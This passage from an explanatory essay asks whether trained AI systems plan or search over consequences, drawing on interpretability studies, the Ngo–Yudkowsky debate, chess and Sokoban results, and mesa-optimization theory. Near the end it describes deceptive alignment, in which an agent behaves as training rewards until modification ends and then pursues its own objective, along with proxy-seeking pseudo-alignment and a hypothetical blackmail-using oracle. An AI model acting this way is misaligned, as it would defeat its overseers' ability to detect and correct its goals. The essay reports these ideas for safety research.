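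The models showed some signs of planning over short phrases. A few couplets involved a feature for a specific upcoming word, such as "night" before "in the night". When the researchers boosted such features in ordinary stories, the 14-billion-parameter model sometimes adapted the words before the intended word, as in "had a recurring dream". But even in the best case, only 10% of outputs made sense, contained the intended word and adapted the words before it.

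Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion after testing 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They calculated the average difference in activations between first lines with two different rhymes, then added it at one position near the end of a new first line. In one example, this changed Google's Gemma 2 9B's second line from "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The team then deleted the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second, and had the model complete the rest. Every model produced the intended rhyme more often than chance. Second lines written after the activations were changed led to the new rhyme about as often as ordinary second lines led to the original one, though the signs of planning were weaker in smaller models.

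The two studies may disagree because their tests differed. Hanna and Ameisen were still steering the model when it finished the line, which could have hidden any help from the line's own words. Maar and colleagues removed the steering and the first line, so only the words of the second line could suggest the rhyme. A model could pass their test by preparing just before the end, since "bathed in a golden" is enough to suggest "light". In the lines that Maar and colleagues analysed in Gemma 2 9B, two attention heads carried most of the rhyme plan, and these heads usually mattered only towards the end of a line. The results of both studies are therefore consistent with planning that covers a short phrase rather than a whole line.

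### Where the rhyme information sits

A model could gather the rhyme information at the line break and use it from there, or look back at the rhyme word whenever it needs to. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested which happens in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters. Probes could recover the coming rhyme at the line break, and in each family the signal was strongest in the largest model. To test whether the models used this information, they replaced activations at one position with those from a poem with a different rhyme. For example, when they replaced some of the activations from a line ending in "fright" with those from a line ending in "fear", the model finished the couplet with "someone would appear".

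In Gemma 3 27B, replacing the activations at the rhyme word redirected the rhyme in the early layers but largely stopped working around layer 30 of 62. At about the same depth, replacing the activations at the line break began to work, and it redirected up to 63% of rhymes. The information that controlled the rhyme had moved from the rhyme word to the line break, mostly through five attention heads. When the researchers changed only what these heads carried between those two positions, they redirected 57% of rhymes.

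In the other 13 models, replacing the activations at the line break had almost no effect, although probes found rhyme information there in several. The larger ones, including Llama 3.1 70B, kept relying on the rhyme word, so size alone does not explain the shift to the line break. A model that relies on the rhyme word may still be planning, because Maar and colleagues changed whole phrases by editing that word's activations. Ma and Rui counted only final rhymes, from five pairs of prompts, so their study does not show whether Gemma also plans the words leading up to the rhyme.

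Jacopin tried the line-break edit on four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. In one set of tests on Gemma 2 2B, the injected word became the first word of the next line in 703 of 720 samples, but the edit did not redirect the rhyme at the end of the line. Replacing all the activations at the line break changed the rhyme in only 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the edit. Jacopin presents this as a limit on how far the Claude result generalises, not as a refutation. The edits left the rhyme word's own activations intact, so the models could still have used the information in them.

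*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) found that Gemma 2 2B improvised its ending to the carrot couplet, "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", but sometimes planned when writing code. One task was to sort pairs by their second item, which is numbered 1 in the programming language. A feature for "1" was active before the model wrote the comma that introduces the sorting rule. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket without adding the rule, and the program failed its test.

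### How far ahead models can plan

Rhyming experiments may understate how far ahead larger models can plan. Xu (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, gave models path-finding problems and required an answer without written intermediate steps. Tiny networks trained from scratch discovered how to plan up to three steps internally, fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five, and GPT-5.4 reached seven after seeing a few examples. A model that had learned a strategy could extend it to eight steps. These gains are small for such a large difference in scale, but the plans involve several dependent steps rather than one upcoming word. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that how far ahead models plan depends on the task. When models generated text from an artificial grammar, their early activations mostly carried information about the next few tokens, but in path-finding they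 carried information about later tokens.

Ordinary pretraining may do little to encourage planning. At each point, the model predicts the next token from the real text so far. If it wrongly favours "a" over "an", the text still continues with "an", and the model predicts "accountant" from there. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning may encourage planning more, because a model that trains on its own outputs has to continue from the tokens it has already produced.

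Simple planning does not seem to require training to follow instructions. Base versions of Qwen-3, which have not had that training, chose "an" correctly somewhat more often than the tuned versions at most sizes, though they did worse at choosing between "is" and "are". Nainani and colleagues likewise found that Gemma's base model already planned, and that the training improved its planning.

### From planned words to effects in the world

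In the rhyme and article experiments, the planned outcome is part of the model's own text. Claude reaches its target once it has written "rabbit". Such planning requires knowledge of how sentences fit together, but not a forecast of how a reader or a computer would respond. The path-finding problems involve moves between places, but the model only has to output an answer. The short-step argument, by contrast, concerns systems that choose actions because of the changes those actions are expected to cause.

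*Before the Choice* (2026) distinguishes between representing a possible future, computing it during the current decision, and using it to guide the choice. An experiment could look for all three in a coding agent that must choose between two commands, one of which would delete a user's file. Researchers would first look for a representation of the deletion that forms before the agent chooses. This representation should depend on the command's actual effect, so it should disappear if a setting elsewhere makes the command harmless.

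The researchers would then edit the representation so that the other command seemed to be the one that deletes the file. An agent that was avoiding the deletion should switch commands. If the user had instead asked the agent to delete the file, the same edit should make it switch the other way. An agent that had only learned to avoid anything associated with deletion would fail this second test. The agent should not have to describe the result afterwards, because otherwise the representation might only be a plan for what to write.

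## Do hard, novel tasks require searching over consequences?

A rhyming couplet or a chess puzzle may be too easy to show whether capable systems have to plan. Some writers expect harder work, such as inventing a technology or running a company for years, to require searching over the consequences of actions. If they are right, a pure predictor can't do such work without an added search, and any system that can do it is already most of a planning agent. The evidence so far partly supports this claim. Hard tasks often need long computations, and systems usually solve new problems by producing and testing many candidates. But the candidates can be chess moves or steps in a proof, which a system can judge without forecasting anything about the outside world.

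### An oracle that only writes plans

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, had a written debate with Yudkowsky about this question in September 2021. Ngo thought that a system trained mainly to predict could come to understand the world better than people do and still lack much of what people use to pursue goals. The language model GPT-3 seemed to be an early example because it could reason about many subjects but became incoherent over longer stretches. Yudkowsky replied that hard problems all require finding an input that the world will turn into a high-scoring result. He argued that very few inputs produce an ambitious result, so anything that reliably finds one must keep track of what leads to what.

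Yudkowsky used books of regulations to explain why rules of thumb are a poor substitute for searching over consequences. Reality is complicated, so even a simple goal can require complicated behaviour. A rulebook that told an official what to do in every situation would need too many entries to manage, because each new circumstance could change the right action. An official who understands the situation can do without the rulebook by looking for an action that serves the goal.

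Suppose an oracle reads a description of a situation and a goal, then writes a plan that would reach the goal but never carries it out. Ngo argued that this oracle reasons about consequences without being a consequentialist, because it doesn't choose its output as a way of achieving something. Yudkowsky agreed that such a system could exist and might be somewhat safer. But he pointed out that a user could enter the real world as the hypothetical situation and connect the output to a machine that follows it, which might take one line of code. On this view, the dangerous part is finding the plan. Yudkowsky compared the oracle to an imaginary time machine that outputs whatever actions will lead to the most paperclips. Following its output would fill the world with paperclips, even though the time machine has no mind or desires.

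Soares, who moderated the debate, restated the idea as a property of plans. A plan to trade five oranges for two apples, and then the two apples for four oranges, loses an orange. The better a plan avoids such waste as circumstances change, the more it looks like the work of something with consistent preferences.

We can't tell from a good plan alone how a system produced it, though. A cookbook contains plans that reliably produce bread, but it doesn't select among possible plans. The argument therefore depends on the task being novel. If nobody has written down a working plan, a system can't copy one, so some process has to find one.

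A forum post, *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, paraphrases the researcher John Wentworth on how hard it would be to find a plan that is both effective and harmless. In a list of every possible plan for curing cancer, ranked by its chance of working, most plans would fail. Most of those that might work involve acquiring resources, and most ways of acquiring resources conflict with human values, because those values are complex and a plan has to be quite specific to respect them. Someone who expects to ask the oracle for 100 plans and pick a harmless one has underestimated how many bad plans there are. Wentworth argues that this difficulty comes from the search itself, so it remains even if the system only gives advice.

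Nobody has measured what most plans are like, and it depends on where the candidates come from. A language model's suggestions resemble things people have written, so they are far from a random sample of all possible plans. Even the best of 100 is usually close to what a person might have proposed. Wentworth's argument is stronger for a search that goes far beyond what people would suggest, which a novel enough task might require.

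### Two explanations for impressive feats

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Steven Byrnes argues that a system acting at random would almost never found a successful company or invent a new science. If a machine does these things, something must explain how it finds the rare actions that work. Byrnes claims that only two explanations hold up in practice. One is consequentialism, which here means having desires about the future and searching for actions that fulfil them. The other is imitation of people who already know what to do.

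Byrnes thinks language models get most of their abilities from imitating people, and that this also explains why they aren't ruthless, since the people they imitate mostly aren't. But Byrnes doesn't think imitation can take a system far beyond human knowledge. On this view, either language models stay near that limit and developers reach superintelligence by another method, or someone modifies language models to draw on consequentialism.

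Human history is the main evidence for this limit. People invented language, science and industry without outside training data. Replying to a comment, Byrnes imagines sealing millions of language models in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. To make comparable progress, the models would need some rule for deciding which new ideas to keep. If they kept whatever seemed right, errors would accumulate. Byrnes argues that only a rule grounded in consequentialism could prevent this, and that the influence of the original human text would fade over the centuries.

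The commenter objected that people do invent things, so a perfect imitation of people would invent things too. If a model failed inside the box, its failure would only show that it imitated people badly. Byrnes answered that a model can imitate a person before and after a month of studying category theory, a branch of mathematics, but can't imitate the learning in between, or at least not well enough to learn a subject missing from its data that way. The commenter also wondered whether capable adults who could remember only the past hour might still invent almost anything by taking obsessive notes. If they could, a model with fixed weights and a good filing system might not need a new kind of learning. Such people would still pursue goals, but with human social instincts, so a faithful imitation of them might be consequentialist without being ruthless.

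In mathematics, a proof checker could supply part of the rule Byrnes asks for. It accepts valid proofs and rejects invalid ones without any preference about the future. But it doesn't show which theorems are worth proving, and most sciences have no equivalent.

Byrnes's two explanations also leave out networks that imitate something other than people. A network can learn from a search program's output, as Leela's policy network did, and then play better than any human it could have imitated instead.

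### Where the need would set in

Ngo accepted that very advanced systems might have to search in a general way, but questioned at what point they would need to. Chess programs beat every human player but cannot even try to take over the world, so some feature must separate chess from the tasks that worry Yudkowsky. Ngo also pointed out that evolution shaped people to compete for power and hardly at all to do science. A machine trained on science might therefore become far better than people at research before it is any good at seizing power.

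Yudkowsky answered that the important difference is generality, especially the ability to learn new domains. Natural selection favored humans who could make stone tools and outwit rivals, and the resulting abilities also let people build nuclear reactors, though selection had never favored anyone for doing that. Likewise, an engineer who trains a machine to drive red cars should expect it to be able to drive blue ones. Yudkowsky said that designers could in principle build a system whose abilities did not carry over in this way, but that nobody knew how, and that ordinary training would not produce one.

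Rohin Shah, a researcher who joined a later discussion, expected heuristics to gradually become deeper until they amounted to the planning Yudkowsky had in mind. He thought Yudkowsky expected a sharper change. If Shah is right, developers will have many intermediate systems to study, and there will be no single level of difficulty at which search becomes necessary.

A comment on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* raised the same question by replacing "cure cancer" with other tasks. These ranged from beating a chess grandmaster to taking over the galaxy, and included writing a poem as good as Shakespeare's, proving the Riemann hypothesis and founding a billion-dollar company. The commenter thought the argument clearly failed for chess and probably failed for the poem and the Riemann hypothesis, but accepted it for taking over the galaxy for the sake of discussion. The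 argument is worded the same way for every task, so the wording alone doesn't show which tasks it covers.

One reply proposed that the danger depends on how hard a task is and how isolated it is from the real world. The commenter asked why tasks should become dangerous at that particular difficulty, and not at half or ten times that difficulty. Another reply defended the argument even for chess. An oracle asked for the plan most likely to win might suggest asking the grandmaster about a trip to Madrid, to hint that it knew about an affair. The commenter answered that such schemes might raise the odds slightly, but that a system can play very well without them, so selecting for good chess need not produce a system that blackmails.

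The Riemann hypothesis is no longer just a hypothetical example. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof found with the company's model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing computer-checkable proofs, and that independent mathematicians verified it with several proof-checkers. According to *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026), Alpöge steered the work, starting in a simpler setting and then moving to one that seemed to let two ideas combine, and Claude supplied a key idea near the end. This fits the commenter's guess, since a person and a model could solve the problem by working on mathematics, without a plan to acquire resources.

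The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is also a reason to be wary of confident guesses about difficulty. In August 2026, three months before the proof, Claude had raised the share of the relevant zeros proven to lie where Riemann predicted from 41.6% to 67.2%, and Anthropic did not expect the same techniques to lead to a full proof.

### Strong chess without look-ahead

Chess is a good test of Yudkowsky's point about rulebooks, because programmers long assumed that strong play required looking ahead. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, score every legal move in each position, which produced about 15 billion scores. They trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict the score from the position and the move. To play, the network scores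 each legal move once and picks the highest, with no code to explore what might happen afterwards.

The network reached a Lichess rating of 2895 in fast games against people, which is grandmaster level, and solved 93.5% of 10,000 puzzles, compared with 99.1% for Stockfish. Most positions are new by the middle of a chess game, so the network could not have been looking up stored answers. It had compressed an enormous rulebook into something much smaller that also covered cases missing from the original.

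The network's rating against other programs was only 2299. The researchers suggested several reasons for the gap, including that people tend to resign lost positions, while programs play on and exploit later mistakes. The network also had trouble finishing winning games, because when many moves led to a near-certain win, it could switch between them without making progress. The researchers therefore had Stockfish check its choice whenever its five best moves all had a predicted chance of winning above 99%. The network also saw only the current position, so it could not detect when a move would repeat an earlier position and allow a draw.

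The experiment shows that an amortised policy can do much of what people once thought required search at the moment of decision. But search still helps explain the result, because the policy was trained on scores that Stockfish computed by searching. Stockfish spent a twentieth of a second on each score, which adds up to about 24 years of computing time. Leela's policy network also suggests that a network of this kind may look ahead inside its activations, even when the code around it runs no search.

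Difficulty and novelty therefore have different effects. Chess is hard but familiar, since an existing program can score as many examples as needed. No such program can label the steps towards an invention that nobody has made, so an amortised policy for that kind of task needs either skills that transfer from other tasks or help from search.

### Long computations and searches

People arguing about whether hard tasks need search often conflate three properties a task can have: (1) it requires many steps that must happen in order, (2) it requires comparing candidate solutions, and (3) it requires judging those candidates by the effects they would have in the real world. A task can have some of these properties without the others.

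| Task | Many steps in order? | Comparing candidates? | Judging real-world outcomes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square a number a million times, keeping only the remainder after each division | Yes | No | No |
| Test a million passwords against a stored code, all at once | No | Yes | No |
| Solve a large Sokoban level | Yes | In all practical methods | No |
| Run a company against competitors | Yes | Probably | Yes |

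Repeated squaring shows that a long computation need not be a search. Each step squares the previous result and keeps the remainder after division by a fixed number, so there is never a choice to make. If the divisor is 77, starting from 5 gives 25, then 9, then 4, then 16. If the divisor is very large and nobody knows its factors, cryptographers believe that the millionth result can't be found without computing all the earlier ones.

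Sokoban shows why some tasks defeat a single pass through a network. A pass has a fixed number of layers, so it performs a fixed number of consecutive steps whatever the size of the puzzle. If each layer passes information only between neighbouring squares, a network with nine layers can't connect a box to a target 30 squares away. A transformer, the design behind most language models, can relate distant squares in one step, so ruling it out takes a more general argument:

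1. Joseph Culberson proved in 1997 that Sokoban is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the set of problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows only polynomially (as a fixed power, such as the square or the cube) with the size of the problem, however long it takes. "Complete" means that anyone can translate any of these problems into a Sokoban level without making it much larger.
2. The number of operations in one pass through a given network also grows only polynomially with the size of the board.
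3. If one pass could solve levels of every size, a computer could therefore solve every problem in PSPACE in polynomial time. Almost all complexity theorists believe that this is impossible, though nobody has proved it.

For ordinary transformers, the conclusion doesn't depend on an unproved assumption. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal showed that one pass of a fixed-depth transformer with realistic numerical precision can solve only problems that need very little memory. Mathematicians have proved that some problems in PSPACE need more memory than that, so one pass can't solve them.

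This argument concerns ever larger levels. For any fixed board size, a big enough network could in principle solve every level in one pass. Any method that runs in polynomial time, including search, also fails on the hardest large levels, so the argument gives no reason to prefer search over other long computations.

A problem that seems to need trial and error may have a direct solution. To find two numbers that add up to 10 and differ by 4, a person could try pairs until one fits. But adding the equations x + y = 10 and x − y = 4 gives 2x = 14, so the numbers are 7 and 3, without comparing any candidates. No one knows a shortcut of this kind for Sokoban. For most unsolved problems in science, no one knows whether a shortcut exists, so search is the default method but may not be the only one.

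### Search in weights, in writing and in code

A system can get around the limit on a single pass by running its network many times. The Sokoban network does this before each move, with the search contained in its weights and activations. A language model does this whenever it writes, because each token it produces becomes part of the input to the next pass. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2024 that a transformer allowed to write a polynomial number of intermediate steps can solve every problem an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. This helps explain why models that plan only seven or eight steps ahead in their activations can handle much longer problems when they write out their steps.

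Written reasoning can be a long computation without being a search, as in long multiplication, but it can also be a search in the full sense. Suppose a model has to make 24 from the numbers 3, 5, 7 and 8, using each once. It might write that 8 × 3 is 24 but leaves 5 and 7 unused, then try again and find that 8 − 5 is 3, 3 × 7 is 21, and 21 + 3 is 24. The text contains two candidates, a standard for scoring them and a choice. To test whether the model's decision depends on this text or was made before the model wrote it, a researcher could alter the text so that it rejects the correct solution and see whether the model then tries something else.

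Outside code can run the same search. In *Tree of Thoughts* (2023), Yao and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 100 puzzles of this type. It solved 4% when it followed a single line of reasoning. When a program had it propose several partial solutions, rate them and continue from the best five, it solved 74%. *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes a more powerful version, in which language models propose proof strategies and Lean checks each step. This system solved nine previously unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

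Developers don't always need to build a special search program for hard, novel problems. eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that a general-purpose reasoning model disproved a conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI had not trained it specifically for mathematics or tailored it to search through proof strategies. The model could still have searched in its written reasoning, so the result doesn't show that such problems can be solved without any search.

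In 2021, Yudkowsky doubted that systems like GPT-3 would lead directly to dangerous AI, partly because an operator could make MuZero search more deeply by giving it more computing time but could not do the same with GPT-3. Operators can now use more computing time by having language models write out longer reasoning or by running larger teams of agents, though how much of the gain comes from reinforcement learning is a separate question.

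The location of a search also affects how easily people can inspect its objective. If the search runs in outside code, they can read the scoring rule. If it runs in the model's written reasoning, they can read that reasoning but can't be sure it is complete. If it runs in the weights, researchers have to reconstruct it with probes and edits, as they did for Sokoban.

### What 10,000 agents searched for

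The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether the equations allow a three-dimensional fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) proves that they do. In the solution, a smooth outside force acting on a fluid at rest produces a vortex that spirals inward, stretches and speeds up without limit, while the total energy stays finite.

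OpenAI staff set the goal. On 1 September 2026, they launched groups of agents on all the open Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize, and on a few others. The official Navier–Stokes problem has four versions, two for proving that fluids always stay smooth and two for proving that they can break down. Staff gave the opposing versions to separate groups. After about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity. Staff then judged Navier–Stokes the most promising target, moved agents to it from the other prize problems and gave them the new result to build on.

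People and software also helped choose which ideas to keep. OpenAI encouraged the groups to try different approaches, then used its coding tool Codex to collect the most useful insights from each and pass them on. Dan Roberts, an OpenAI researcher quoted in The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*, compared the staff's role to that of a bumblebee carrying information between groups. A group of roughly 10,000 agents produced the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model took 17 more hours to translate it into Lean and check it.

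The whole effort was therefore a search in which many approaches ran in parallel and resources moved towards those that looked best. If all 10,000 agents had worked for the full 88 hours, their combined effort would have been about a century. They produced around 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes and sent 2.7 million messages, or one message for every 48,000 tokens, so most of the text was probably their own working. OpenAI's account doesn't establish how much the model searched within its activations.

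In one sense, the agents did search over consequences. They had to find a force that would drive a fluid from rest to infinite speed, which matches Yudkowsky's description of a hard problem, except that the fluid existed only in equations and a proof checker could judge the answer. The agents did not have to forecast how their proof would affect anyone. They did take some real actions, such as running code, reading saved web pages and messaging one another, and may well have chosen these for their expected usefulness, but their final objective was a valid proof rather than a change in the outside world.

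This case is consistent with Yudkowsky's position, and he anticipated something like it. In the debate with Ngo, he allowed that a system might prove a theorem somewhat beyond human reach by combining a wide memory of fairly shallow patterns with a very deep search. He also said that an AI mathematician built like GPT-3 would need an outer framework to direct its search. The case also fits Ngo's expectation that machines could become superb at proving theorems without having goals about the real world. But the proof can't confirm that the model had no such goals, because the only evidence is what the agents produced while OpenAI kept them monitored and isolated.

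The result is only a weak test of Byrnes's claim that imitation can't take a system far beyond human knowledge, because people had already done much of the work. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the approach to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who built solutions that break down by combining an infinite series of well-behaved layers. Their method needed an outside force that was not smooth enough to meet the prize's conditions, and the agents overcame that obstacle. The idea of focusing on the force also came from people, and it was unusual. Scientific American notes that most experts left the force out of the equations because they assumed it made no difference. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician who worked on the same approach with Alpöge, has also raised the possibility that OpenAI benefited from their unpublished work.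 OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw it, but can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

So the agents went beyond what people had done, but they did not make the centuries of progress without human help that Byrnes's sealed box requires. They also used mathematical validity to decide which ideas to keep. Byrnes says this kind of search can be harmless even when it is ruthless, as in chess or chip design.

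### When no checker can judge the answer

Yudkowsky gave three reasons to expect science to be more dangerous than theorem-proving. People have to understand and judge the answers, since no program can check them. The system has to form hypotheses about the real world. It also often has to design experiments, which means choosing an action because its results would distinguish between two hypotheses. Designing experiments is almost by definition a search over real outcomes, although the desired outcome is information. Yudkowsky thought that a system that only analysed data it hadn't helped collect, such as particle collider records, would fall between mathematics and active science.

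Running a company is further along the same scale. Customers and competitors respond to what the company does, so its managers can't test a strategy without using it, and last year's good decisions may fail this year. A policy trained on the records of successful companies could handle much of the routine work. When circumstances change in ways the records don't cover, the policy would have to adapt some other way, most obviously by comparing the likely results of several options. That comparison could still happen outside the model. For example, a board of directors could ask a predictor about each option and then vote.

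Many tasks fall between these cases, and nobody knows in advance what they require. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts the shapes of proteins without planning anything in the world. Yudkowsky had long expected superintelligent machines to solve that problem, but he admitted to Ngo that nobody could have said in 2008 that such a narrow system would do it by 2021. Ngo asked why designing molecular machines would be any different, which Yudkowsky considered a possible crux of their disagreement. If the design work required no new kind of thinking beyond protein folding, a successor to AlphaFold could do it just as safely, but Yudkowsky did not believe it would turn out that way.

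## If training produces a search process, what does it search for?

People wrote the reward used to train the Sokoban network, but training produced the standard the network uses to choose between routes, and it could have produced a different one. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues introduced the usual vocabulary for this problem in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They call a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. Training fits this definition because it searches for network weights that score well. They call the training process the base optimizer and its standard the base objective. If the trained network also runs a search, it is a mesa-optimizer, and the standard its search uses is the mesa-objective.

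Whether a system is an optimizer depends on how it works inside. A bottle cap keeps water in because a designer searched for a shape that would, but the cap doesn't search for anything. Evan Hubinger explained in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP that optimizers are defined this way because a network that follows a collection of rules and one that pursues an internal objective can behave identically throughout training, then act very differently in a new situation.

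### Why training might select a searcher

Training doesn't favor search on some tasks, such as tic-tac-toe, where a few simple rules are enough for perfect play. In a more varied task, rules fixed during training have to cover every situation in advance, while a search only has to find a good action for the current situation, even if that situation never came up in training.

Training tends to favour simple solutions, and a search procedure that can solve any maze can be shorter than a list of every turn in one long maze. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a strong enough preference for short programs could therefore produce a general maze-solver even if training contained only one maze.

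They describe the trade-off with a simple model. Suppose an environment contains N kinds of situation, each needing a completely different policy. Training can apply P bits of optimization, where one bit halves the set of policies still under consideration. It can spend f(x) of these bits on building a network that does x bits of searching whenever it runs. The rest go into rules, and have to be shared among the N situations. The best amount of search is then

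x* = argmax [ (P − f(x)) / N + x ]

An extra bit of search is worth having as long as it costs training fewer than N bits. If P is 10,000 and f(x) is x², for example, the results are:

| Kinds of situation (N) | Best amount of search (x) | Optimization per situation with search | With rules alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 1,002.5 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 50 | 125 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 10 |

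Search barely helps with ten kinds of situation, but with 1,000 it accounts for everything. This result depends heavily on how many bits the first working search requires. If it required another 2,000, rules alone would do better with ten situations (1,000 against 802.5), and search would do only slightly better with 100 (105 against 100). Gradient descent might not find a search at all, because it improves a network in small steps and half a search algorithm may be useless.

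The model's least realistic assumption is that situations have nothing in common. A rule learned from one chess position often helps in another. Hubinger and colleagues guessed that a network without built-in search would plausibly have to learn something like tree search to play chess well. The evidence since then is mixed. Leela's network looks ahead in some sharp positions. The network trained on Stockfish's scores reached grandmaster level, but nobody has shown that it looks ahead.

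Other features of training also affect whether a network learns to search. A penalty on running time favours rules worked out in advance, and if programmers build in a search, the network gains less by learning its own. Memory that lasts from one step to the next favours search, because it gives the network longer to compute. The Sokoban network had such memory, many different levels to learn from and only 1.29 million parameters. In the 2024 study by Taufeeque and colleagues, most of the network's ability to benefit from extra thinking time appeared within the first 4% of training.

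### Why the learned objective may match only in training

Training usually selects a network for what it does, with little regard for why. Hubinger and colleagues express this in two lines, assuming that the network finds the best policy by its own standard:

θ* = argmax_θ E[ O_base(π_θ) ]

π_θ = argmax_π E[ O_mesa(π | θ) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights and π_θ for the policy it follows. The network chooses the policy that scores best on its mesa-objective, and training keeps the weights whose policy scores best on the base objective. Training never compares the two objectives directly.

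Suppose an agent learns to navigate mazes and earns a reward for reaching a door, and every door in training is red. An agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things behave identically and earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors, the first agent goes to a door and the second goes, just as skilfully, to a red object. Hubinger and colleagues call the second agent pseudo-aligned, meaning its objective agrees with the base objective on the training data but not in general.

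They give several reasons why training might favour the wrong objective:

- Many objectives can fit the same training data, and most of them differ from the intended one elsewhere.
- A substitute may be simpler to encode. Redness is closer to the raw image than the concept of a door is.
- A substitute can save computation. An agent that directly seeks something associated with reward doesn't have to work out why it is worth seeking.
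- A substitute may need fewer working parts, so a gradual training process can reach it sooner.

More varied training helps, since a few mazes with blue doors would distinguish the two agents. But the number of alternative objectives grows quickly with the complexity of the intended one. If the intended objective takes 20 bits to write down, there are about a million shorter ones. Twenty well-chosen tests could eliminate nearly all of them if each ruled out half of those remaining. Objectives that agree with the intended one in every test anyone thinks to run are harder to rule out.

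These arguments show how a mismatch could arise but don't establish how often it will. Hubinger and colleagues say no complete theory predicts which objective a mesa-optimizer will learn.

### What a world model contributes

A mesa-optimizer needs states and outcomes over which an objective can be defined, and predictions that its search can use. An accurate world model supplies both, but it does not determine the objective. In the maze, a model that represents doors, colours and walls is equally useful for seeking doors and for seeking red things. Likewise, the warehouse robot's model did not determine how much a broken crate should count.

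What the model represents does limit which objectives are available. Hubinger and colleagues use human evolution as an analogy, though they don't expect it to survive close scrutiny. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, but early humans had no way of learning that genes existed. A desire to spread them would have required an inborn concept of DNA, whereas food and pain were easy to represent. A richer world model can therefore make the intended objective easier to learn, but it also provides more objectives that could be learned instead.

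Improving the world model can change an agent's behaviour without changing its objective. In one of the paper's examples, a cleaning robot's objective is to minimise the amount of stuff in existence, and it wrongly believes that the dirt it removes is destroyed. It cleans well, so training rewards it. If it later learns that the dirt still exists, it has no reason to keep cleaning.

An agent's world model can also represent the base objective as a fact about training without the agent adopting that objective. The paper illustrates this with an agent that runs five times and whose objective is to reach corner B of a small grid as often as possible, while training rewards it for reaching corner A. Training can change the agent after each of the first two runs, but not later. If the agent goes to B on the first run, training changes its objective, and it goes to A from then on. If it goes to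 A twice, it keeps its objective and can go to B three times. An agent that knows all this can therefore reach B more often by doing what training rewards until training ends. Hubinger and colleagues call this deceptive alignment. It requires an objective that extends beyond the current run, a model of what training rewards, and an expectation that the threat of modification will end. Knowing more about the world provides only the second of these, though it could also inform the third.

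### A search that could take another target

If a network's objective is separate from its search process, people with good enough interpretability tools might be able to replace the objective. John Wentworth proposed this in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022). People would find the search process and the network's internal concept for what they want, such as the user's intention, and connect the two. The proposal assumes that the network has concepts people can identify and a search process that can be given different targets. It would remove any mismatch between the base objective and the mesa-objective, but people would still have to choose a good target. Wentworth did not consider it robust enough for a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

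Wentworth defended the second assumption in a follow-up, *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*. The essay defines general-purpose search as a process that takes any of a wide range of goals and returns a plan that achieves it. Such a process can start from constraints instead of generating complete plans at random and discarding the bad ones. For example, someone planning a trip to the grocery store might start with the tightest constraint, a gap in their calendar, and then choose a shop near where they will be then.

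Wentworth's main argument is that search is recursive. To plan a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle, a program can first look for a route to Sacramento, which is a smaller problem of the same kind. A network that can give its search a new goal for each subproblem needs only one search procedure, and training favours compact solutions. The search would then be useful partly because it can take different goals.

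Efficient search also needs heuristics to narrow down the options, and Wentworth expects many of these to depend more on the environment than on the goal. For example, checking the calendar first helps someone short of time plan either a meeting or a holiday. A search can also create heuristics by temporarily ignoring some constraints. If you ignore a maze's walls, the shortest route is a straight line, so straight-line distance to the exit is a rough guide to which way to explore, wherever the exit is.

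Rohin Shah disagreed in the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. He thought retargetable search was a very specific guess about how intelligence works, supported by fairly weak arguments. He also argued that training selects strongly for computational efficiency. A model that can perform 10¹⁵ operations can't examine 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten plans, or a million, but then most of the work is generating good candidates, and changing the standard for comparing them may not change which plans the model generates.

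Shah distinguished two possible designs. If the whole network is one search with a single permanent goal, training could fill it with shortcuts that work only for that goal. If the search is a component that other parts use for different tasks, those parts determine what the system pursues, and it isn't clear which target to replace. Wentworth had the second design in mind and answered that people should replace only the goal of the outermost search, which would still set its own subgoals. Shah accepted that a trained network could have this structure and that his point about efficiency did not clearly count against it. He still expected real systems to be tuned closely to their training domains, with search playing a minor role.

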